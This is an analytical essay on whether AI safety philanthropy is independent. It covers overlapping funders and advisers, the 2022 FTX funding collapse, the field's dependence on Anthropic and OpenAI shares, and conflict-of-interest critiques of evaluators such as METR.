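Another sign of dependence is how much of a grantee's budget comes from one funder. Coefficient Giving supplied $25.6 million, or 36 percent, of the $71 million that BlueDot's chief executive said it had raised. That makes BlueDot less dependent than Resolution, which has no other funder. But nobody has published these shares for the field as a whole.

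BlueDot is another case where funders linked by money may also share judgments. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed it a programme that helps people move into AI safety careers, along with a grant to support the work. BlueDot offers to introduce new projects it has funded to Coefficient Giving and Longview, so a founder could meet three organisations from the funder table through a single chain of introductions.

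Some of the same people also have roles at several funders. By November 2026, Lightcone Commons had named fifteen evaluators. At least three of them, Zvi Mowshowitz, Nate Soares and Scott Alexander, had been recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the fund's 2025 list and its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Two more, Lowe Lundin and Caleb Parikh, run or advise the Transformative AI Fund.

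Schmidt Sciences also has links to other funders. Its AI safety programme lists as advisers JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and Ajeya Cotra, who used to work at Coefficient Giving. The programme's head left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026.

Such links weaken the case for counting each organisation as an independent check. If Zhang misjudges a project, his mistake could affect grants at both his own fund and Schmidt Sciences. But people on the same panel often disagree, and the links can also prevent two funders from unknowingly paying for the same thing.

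Funders can also influence one another without sharing staff. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that four of its regrantors gave the research group Timaeus its first $143,000 in August 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $276,000 for Timaeus in 2025, and the group later merged with Resolution, which won the $160 million grant. Manifund presents this as proof that small funders can find good projects early, and it may be right. But if the later funders treated the earlier grants as evidence of quality, their approvals were not independent, and a mistake by the first four regrantors could have carried over into a grant more than a thousand times as large as theirs.

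There is less evidence that grantees change their plans to please funders. Lewars, in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), doesn't say how often groups changed their plans because they were concerned about Coefficient Giving's opinion. Researchers could ask grantees which projects they had dropped before applying, but nobody seems to have published such a survey, and grantees might hesitate to answer candidly.

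One new procedure gives established groups a say over what other groups can do. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the S-process, can refuse to handle a grant even if a recommender wants to fund it. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC invited organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding to review 30 to 35 disputed proposals in 2026. Nine took part, giving positive or negative opinions or abstaining.

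Four of the nine agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Three of them had received recommendations in the 2025 round. Organisations that depend on a fund were therefore advising it on proposals from possible competitors, and some of those proposals might have embarrassed them.

The panel has no formal power, and the company says it was wrong when it first told recommenders that the panel could veto grants. But the company's chief executive acknowledged that some grants recommenders supported did not go ahead. If the organiser can reject a project after consulting its critics, one enthusiastic recommender is no longer enough to get it funded.

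### Disagreement within the same circle

Campos and Schiff describe a community that shares a culture but argues constantly about strategy. They trace much of the field to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose leading thinkers considered alignment extremely difficult and expected AI to improve suddenly at some point. Campos founded SaferAI, which Tallinn also funds.

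From 2015, a more optimistic group gained influence. Its central figures were Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. They expected slower progress that would give people time to learn from weaker systems. Karnofsky built Coefficient Giving's AI programme, which had given $330 million by 2023. Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Christiano founded the research centre from which METR emerged.

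METR and MIRI therefore come from rival branches of the same community, and Tallinn funds both. Their supporters have read many of the same writings but reached opposite conclusions about whether AI companies should continue, so a shared culture does not force donors into one strategy. Campos and Schiff argue that such disputes last because they depend on guesses about the future, such as how a company's leaders will behave when the danger grows.

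Funders also make different choices about the same groups. In 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, was recommended for $1.3 million of Tallinn's money, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, was recommended for $777,000. By then Good Ventures had stopped funding many groups of both kinds.

Changing the evaluators may be enough to change which projects get funded. In late 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants had similar applicants and the same largest funder, but only Lightspeed's recommenders backed three moratorium projects. The sample is small and the grants were modest, but the split suggests that a donor can get some independence by choosing different advisers, even if no new large donor appears.

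But one funder's refusal and another's grant don't prove that the field has hedged well, because that depends on the size of the bets that would survive if the biggest funder were wrong. Lightcone's $1.3 million was less than 1 percent of the Resolution grant.

### Assumptions the donors share

Some shared assumptions are fairly harmless even if they are wrong. If advanced AI turned out to be easy to control, almost every grant in this field would achieve little, but there would also be no catastrophe to prevent. The donors would have wasted money that could have bought malaria nets, a real loss but a much smaller one than the disaster they feared.

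The donors' error is more serious if AI is dangerous but they have misjudged where the danger lies or who can stop it. The table gives three plausible examples.

| What might turn out to be true | Work likely to fail together | Work with a better chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies ignore warnings and shut out outsiders | Voluntary testing, safety methods that companies must adopt | Binding laws, campaigns for a halt |
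| AI improves too suddenly for people to learn from weaker systems | Testing, experimental research, gradual regulation | A halt agreed in advance |
| Governments refuse to act | Policy work, campaigns for a treaty | Methods that companies want to use |

No strategy does well in every row, so some hedging happens naturally even among donors who talk constantly. Most of Coefficient Giving's large publicised grants are in the middle column of the first two rows. A donor who mainly wanted to offset Coefficient Giving's mistakes would start with the campaigns and laws in the first row, even if they thought it was probably right.

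People in the field differ about how great the danger is. In a survey of 59 leaders and thinkers before a summit on existential risk in February 2026, the median estimate was a 25 percent chance that AI or something else would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The mean was 34 percent, so some respondents must have given far higher numbers. But attending the summit suggests that someone already takes the danger seriously, and the survey did not include people who had left the field or never joined it.

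### How funders choose people

Grantmakers tend to have similar careers, which can give them the same blind spots. A critic who had run an AI policy group reviewed the public profiles of AI safety grantmakers at five institutions, including Coefficient Giving, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The critic found none who had made grants at a foundation outside effective altruism, and counted about four people with an academic style of work for every political advocate.

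LinkedIn profiles can leave things out, and the critic had wanted more money for advocacy. But the count could partly explain why funders neglect campaigns. A grantmaker who has written research papers can tell a good research proposal from a bad one, but may not know what a competent protest movement looks like. If most grantmakers have this problem, separate foundations will make the same mistake without discussing it.

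Funders also choose from a limited supply of applicants, so even funders who make decisions independently can't back an organisation that nobody has started. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that the organisation and other funders don't get promising applications for most of the work they want done, such as policy work in important countries that few groups cover.

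Projects such as BlueDot's courses and MATS increase the supply of researchers, but they may also make it more uniform. Suppose 100 new researchers learn about AI safety from the same course, and the course gives too little attention to some danger. They could then go to work at 20 organisations with 10 different funders and still share that gap. Campos and Schiff cite an earlier criticism of AI safety as a "near-monoculture", and shared training could sustain such a monoculture even after the money had spread out.

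Donors would make their bets more independent by hiring outsiders than by hiring the same people under a new name. Giving money to a few people whose judgment differs from their own, as Tallinn does with the Freedom Track, would also help. But donors have to trust such people before their choices have produced good results, and they usually find it easier to trust people who think as they do.

### Political attacks on the whole network

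Grantees can share a reputation even if they have nothing else in common. In November 2025 David Sacks used Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research to attack what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune reported that she named four donors: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose FTX fortune collapsed in 2022. She described Moskovitz's organisation as by far the largest source of funding.

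The list unfairly puts a convicted fraudster beside three donors who had nothing to do with his crimes, but it shows how this kind of risk works. A politician can dismiss a METR report without finding an error in it by saying that the same billionaires fund both METR and protests against AI companies, which is true in Tallinn's case.

Funding a wide range of strategies doesn't protect against this and can make it worse. Tallinn's grant to PauseAI may hedge his grant to METR, but it also gives METR's opponents a reason to call METR part of a campaign. The risk is probably smaller for technical researchers, because a company can test their methods regardless of who funded them.

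Critics also exaggerate the network's size. A later report by a conservative group put its spending at $5.9 billion. Trace's $3.5 billion figure is incomplete, but it also includes many animal welfare grants. Coefficient Giving has given $7 billion to all causes since it began, largely for work such as global health. The $5.9 billion figure therefore probably includes a lot of money that had nothing to do with AI. The criticism that a few people pay for much of the field is more accurate, and correcting the figure would do little to answer it.

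Coefficient Giving disputed Weiss-Blatt's account, Fortune reported. Because policy groups need donors who suit their politics and country, Coefficient Giving usually advises other donors on where to give instead of pooling their money. This makes sense for a conservative group that would lose its audience if it took Moskovitz's money. But if a conservative donor funds that group on Coefficient Giving's recommendation, a determined critic can still trace the connection.

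The Survival and Flourishing Fund has responded partly by choosing its grantees more carefully. Its organisers say they don't want to work with people who spread calls for violence, or to recommend work that would predictably inflame public debate about AI. In October 2026 the fund withdrew a recommendation for one researcher because of his public statements.

A rule against funding calls for violence is easy to defend and protects every other grantee, but a rule against "inflaming" debate is much vaguer. A campaign for a pause has to alarm people to succeed, so a cautious funder could use the second rule to reject the strategy that would hedge its other bets. The organisers also expect to decline more AI grants if AI causes more chaos, which is when a pause campaign would be most likely to win public support.

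Donors outside the usual circle could reduce the shared risk. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund, whose managing director called for more independent capital. A European policy group backed by Beckers would be harder to portray as a front for American billionaires. But he also appears on Astralis's homepage, and the fund's earlier grantees include Apollo Research, a well-established AI safety group. His money makes the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tallinn, but it will diversify the bets only if his staff choose projects the others would have missed.

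## Whether the money depends on the AI companies

Funders who own the same shares can run short of money at the same time, even if they disagree about every grant. Something similar happened to AI safety groups in 2022, when one large funder went bankrupt while another's investments were falling. Several of today's largest funders own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, so if both companies lost value, METR, Redwood and PauseAI could all lose funding at once.

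### The losses of 2022

FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, was worth $32 billion before it went bankrupt in November 2022. It had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, citing the New York Times. The total overstates FTX's role as an AI safety donor, because $500 million of it was an investment in Anthropic, which left roughly $30 million for all the other organisations.

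FTX executives had also launched the Future Fund, which paid for work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term problems. Its staff resigned as FTX failed. In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire* estimated that the fund would never pay about $90 million of the grants it had promised across all its causes.

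The bankruptcy proceedings could also force grantees to return money they had already received. Some grantees wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors and customers instead of spending it. MITRE, a research nonprofit, and Our World in Data, a statistics website, had seen red flags months earlier and decided not to go ahead with Future Fund grants. Neither would say what the red flags were.

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was the obvious funder to step in, since it had no money in FTX. But Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, and Meta's share price fell by almost two-thirds that year. Karnofsky wrote in a statement for the organisation that its capital had shrunk over the past year, partly because of Meta, though Meta shares were a smaller part of the portfolio than some people assumed. He paused most new long-termist grants, including those for AI safety, but kept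 existing commitments and promised money where a funding gap would badly disrupt a core grantee's work.

The pause lasted until about the end of December. A month later, Open Philanthropy wrote in an update that it had raised its standard for grants. To set the new standard, staff ranked past grants from Open Philanthropy and the FTX funders. They then estimated how much they could spend each year if they used up the long-termist money over 20 to 50 years, and looked at which of the ranked grants would fit that budget. They relied heavily on intuition in making the final choice.

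Future Fund grantees left without funding could apply for help through a special Open Philanthropy programme, and other large donors could contribute or ask to see suitable applications. Open Philanthropy recorded $753,162 for individuals who needed to change their career plans. That is less than 1 percent of the $90 million, but it excludes help for organisations, so the total was larger.

Smaller funders could not fill the gap. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was so unsure of its income that it put on hold roughly the weakest 40 percent of the grants that met its standard. In the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one applicant reported hearing nothing for four months.

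Coefficient Giving later disclosed that its available assets had fallen by half and then recovered half of the loss, which would leave them at about 75 percent of their peak. Its giving still grew. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports over $650 million in recommended grants for 2022, up from roughly $400 million in 2021, though Coefficient Giving had aimed for about $800 million. A funder that spends only a small part of its fortune each year can keep giving through a steep market fall, whereas the Future Fund had nothing left to spend.

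The boom before the crash made the damage worse. The Future Fund had added so much money so quickly that people left their jobs to start new AI safety groups. A few months later the money was gone, and the field had about as much funding as before but many more people who needed it.

### Who owns AI shares now

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It raised more than $81 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation, the largest initial public offering ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes nonprofits preparing to expand based on what the company and its founders have promised to give.

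| Holder | Holding | Approximate value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | $130 billion |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of their equity, pledged to charity | $112 billion |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic | $74 billion |
| Good Ventures | Anthropic shares | no confirmed figure |
| Jaan Tallinn | Anthropic shares | no confirmed figure |

The OpenAI figure comes from Olson and implies that the whole company is worth $500 billion. Olson also reports that Anthropic matched early employees' donations three to one, which means that many smaller donors will be giving away money that came from the same company.

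Good Ventures' stake is the hardest to value. The commentator Kevin Bass, posting as kevinnbass (2026), put it at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, but no filing or statement from Good Ventures confirms that figure. Outside estimates of Moskovitz's fortune have been wrong before. In 2022, *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* quoted Moskovitz saying that Bloomberg's estimate of his wealth looked close but missed about $3 billion held in foundations, and that Forbes's estimate was about half of Bloomberg's.

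It is easier to find out who invested in Anthropic than what their shares are worth. Tallinn led the company's first major funding round in 2021, and its announcement also listed Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research as investors. Manifund says the centre is now called Macroscopic. Five funders in Manifund's list are either investors in that round or backed by one: Coefficient Giving, Macroscopic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons and Schmidt Sciences. Together with the OpenAI Foundation, these five account for about 80 percent of the AI safety money Manifund expected for 2026.

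The portion of the money that depends on AI shares may be below 80 percent, because some of these investors may have sold theirs, and all of them except the OpenAI Foundation have large sources of wealth outside Anthropic and OpenAI. But Moskovitz's other wealth came from a company that is also spending heavily on AI, so Chen has good reason to suspect that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both heavily exposed to AI.

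### The $40 billion forecast

AI safety funding will depend more on the AI companies if Anthropic's and OpenAI's new millionaires give as much as people hope. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the two companies' listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith in September 2026 that if the owners spent 10 percent of that each year, American giving would rise by about $40 billion a year, or four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

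Neither condition is certain. OpenAI had not listed its shares when Anthropic did. Spending 10 percent a year would be fast, since American law requires most private foundations to spend only about 5 percent. At that rate, the total would be $18.5 billion. As Stan points out, Berger was describing a model's projection, and no one has committed to giving these sums. The $40 billion would also have to cover every cause, including malaria and museums. Berger said he had basically no idea how much of it would pass through Coefficient Giving.

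An early crash would shrink the forecast. If the shares lost 80 percent of their value before donors could sell, the $370 billion would become $74 billion, and giving away a tenth of that each year would provide $7.4 billion. In Asterisk's July 2026 discussion, *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the hosts worried instead that money would arrive faster than anyone could use it well.

Funders are already spending more because they expect this money. Coefficient Giving, quoted in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, cited growing expectations of future giving from Good Ventures and others when explaining why it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. One advantage of spending early is that a charity keeps the malaria nets it has already bought even if share prices crash. But grantees may hire for a level of funding that never arrives, as they did in 2022.

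### What a crash would do

If a fraction *a* of a field's funding comes from AI stocks, and those stocks lose a fraction *f* of their value, then 1 − *af* of the funding remains. If 80 percent of the funding comes from AI stocks and they fall by 80 percent, 1 − 0.64, or 36 percent, remains.

| Share of funding from AI shares | Left after a 50% fall | Left after an 80% fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 90% | 84% |
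| 40% | 80% | 68% |
| 80% | 60% | 36% |

The good that grants do might fall by less than the money does. If ten times the money does twice the good, as Karnofsky guessed, 36 percent of the money does about 74 percent of the good. But his guess is about fields that have had time to adjust to their size. A group that suddenly loses two-thirds of its income has to lay people off halfway through projects, and some of them won't come back.

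The calculation also assumes that grants fall in proportion to wealth, which they didn't at Coefficient Giving in 2022. The OpenAI Foundation could protect its grantees even more easily. If its $130 billion in assets fell by 80 percent, it would still have $26 billion, and the $250 million that Manifund expected it to spend on AI safety in 2026 would be less than 1 percent of that. The groups most at risk are those counting on gifts from Anthropic staff who haven't yet been able to sell their shares.

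Before a strategy summit in October 2026, Chen asked about five well-informed people for their "p(crash)", the chance that the leading AI companies' value or revenue would fall drastically, say by 80 percent, within two years. One, who is generally optimistic about the companies, thought the chance was not that low. That person had asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, and would have guessed higher than its estimate of 10 percent. Another comment was that AI systems are now superhuman forecasters, so someone could have them estimate the odds.

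If there is a 10 percent chance of losing 64 percent of the field's funding, the expected loss is only 6.4 percent. A risk-neutral donor might accept that in exchange for the shares' growth. A grantee with six months of savings and one source of income has more reason to worry, because it could run out of money if the loss happened.

One commenter replied to Chen that a crash might be fine, because funding would matter much less then. If the shares fell because AI had stopped improving, people would have more time to make it safe, and a smaller budget might be enough. Another commenter said that funders should work out what problem they would then face, and asked whether Chinese AI would stall as well. Chen agreed that dangerous self-improving AI would probably be further off, but noted that the crash could also have a political cause, such as the government shutting Anthropic down in favour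 of a rival.

The harm a crash does depends heavily on its cause. Suppose a dollar for safety does 3 units of good if AI keeps advancing and 1 if it stalls. The crash in the example removes $64 of every $100 in funding. The loss is 64 units of good if AI has stalled, but 192 if Anthropic and OpenAI have lost out to competitors who are still building more powerful models. The comforting reply to Chen covers only the first case. Funders who hold Anthropic shares to have more money when AI moves fast should worry about the second, because their shares would lose value even though AI is moving fast.

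Some Anthropic employees told one of Chen's commenters that an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy, though the commenter wasn't sure they were right. If they are, swapping Anthropic shares for a broad stock fund would protect a donor less than it seems.

### Whether critics of AI companies can be independent

A funder that owns shares in an AI company can have a conflict of interest even if the shares never fall. Bass claims that METR can't judge Anthropic fairly because the donors who support AI evaluators and critics own Anthropic shares and would have less to give if the company failed. He says the same donors support the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism about AI, and concludes that they are paying both to publicise the danger and to sell the solution. He has called for Congress to investigate.

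Part of this is true, since Tallinn owns Anthropic shares and his money helps fund METR. Stan makes the same point more soberly, arguing that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their valuations. But Bass's claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll is false. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones.

Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, adds personal connections, including Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei. He notes that Anthropic encourages new hires to pledge some of their equity to charity and that some employees reportedly plan to support groups linked to effective altruism. These ties matter even if nobody is dishonest. A donor who made a fortune at Anthropic may sincerely believe that the most cost-effective safety work is work that companies like Anthropic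 can accept. Grantees could adopt that belief without anyone asking them to.

But the direct financial incentive for METR is very weak. If Bass's figure of $7.7 billion is right and a harsh METR report lowered Anthropic's value by 1 percent, Good Ventures would lose $77 million. It would spread that loss over many years and causes, and METR's share would be tiny. METR has more to fear from a donor who dislikes the report and cuts METR's grant, or from Anthropic, which could withdraw the access METR needs for its work.

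Defenders of these arrangements can point out that, according to Bass, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, so any gain will go to charity and not to him. But the foundation still has a reason to want the shares to rise, since a gain would give it more money for grants it believes in.

Coefficient Giving went further in October 2026. It will now normally give any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies straight to a malaria charity, as announced in Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). This is meant to keep its AI policy work credibly independent, because neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures would have a stake in the companies it funds. It is a better safeguard than moving shares to the donor's own foundation, but it applies to new investments, so it doesn't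 obviously cover the Anthropic shares Moskovitz bought in 2021.

Berger also told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and lacks the personal stakes that others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. The S-process's conflict-of-interest rule wouldn't cover the problem Bass describes, because it applies to recommenders and the conflict lies with the person whose money they direct.

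The best test of the money's independence is whether the groups that take it hold back when they could hurt the AI companies, and the most visible groups don't. In October 2026 METR questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk report (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but it found the report far too weak to rule out dangerous misalignment with confidence. Mowshowitz, who helps direct Tallinn's money, calls Anthropic a frustrating company with an inadequate safety culture.

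In an even clearer case, the Center for AI Safety, which Coefficient Giving has funded, led a public statement on the risks Anthropic was taking. It came the day before Anthropic's listing, when bad publicity could have cost shareholders the most. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, who write the centre's newsletter. Tallinn himself wants companies to stop training new models, which would be unlikely to benefit his shares.

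Grantees have also criticised their funders. In a discussion of the FTX collapse below the statement by Beckstead and colleagues, someone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that the institute had often criticised Coefficient Giving, by far its largest funder up to then. The commenter didn't think this had hurt the institute's chances of getting more money.

The money could still have effects that outsiders wouldn't see. An evaluator might soften a sentence or never propose a study. The lack of publicised Coefficient Giving grants to pause campaigns is equally consistent with Bass's theory and with the funder's stated views on AI. Someone could compare how evaluators treat Anthropic with how they treat companies their donors have no stake in, but nobody seems to have published this.

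### Ways to reduce the dependence

Selling AI shares helps with both problems. If a field gets 80 percent of its funding from AI shares and those shares fall by 80 percent, it keeps 36 percent of its money. If it had sold half of them before the fall, it would keep 68 percent, and its donors would have less reason to care how Anthropic does. But donors who sell give up later growth. Someone who sold in early 2025 would have missed an enormous rise, and Tallinn wants to own AI shares because they should pay most when AI advances quickly. Anthropic's founders can't sell most of their shares yet.

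Moving shares into a foundation doesn't protect the money from a crash, because the foundation loses as much as the donor would have. Giving the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation transfers the risk to that charity. It has warned its supporters that the gift will produce no cash for some time and that it needs their donations as much as ever.

Grantees can protect themselves with reserves. If a group that raises and spends $10 million a year loses 64 percent of its income, savings of $6.4 million would let it keep its staff for a year while it looks for new donors. Many funders dislike grantees holding that much money, but they might be more willing to allow it if they remembered how long the Long-Term Future Fund's applicants waited in 2023.

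Multi-year grants help only if the funder pays early or has set the money aside. The Future Fund's promises became worthless when FTX failed, while Coefficient Giving kept its promises. A grantee with a three-year pledge therefore needs to know what assets back the later payments. Being paid in advance makes a grantee more independent, since the funder can't withdraw the money after an unwelcome report. But it also makes it harder for the funder to stop paying for work that is going badly, which is probably why almost a third of Resolution's grant comes with conditions.

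Other donors make the field less dependent on AI companies only if their wealth comes from elsewhere. If Coefficient Giving's next big donors are Anthropic employees, the field will have more donors, but its funding will depend just as much on AI companies.

Government money depends much less on one company's shares. Berger told Smith that the official AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere have had trouble keeping staff, and he sees philanthropy as a way to build expertise that regulators can hire later. But a government that wants AI to advance faster could cut off an evaluator that says AI should slow down. Public money works best as one of several sources. If METR got a quarter of its budget from governments, a quarter from donors with no AI shares and half from donors whose giving fell by 80 percent in a crash, it would keep 60 percent of its income.
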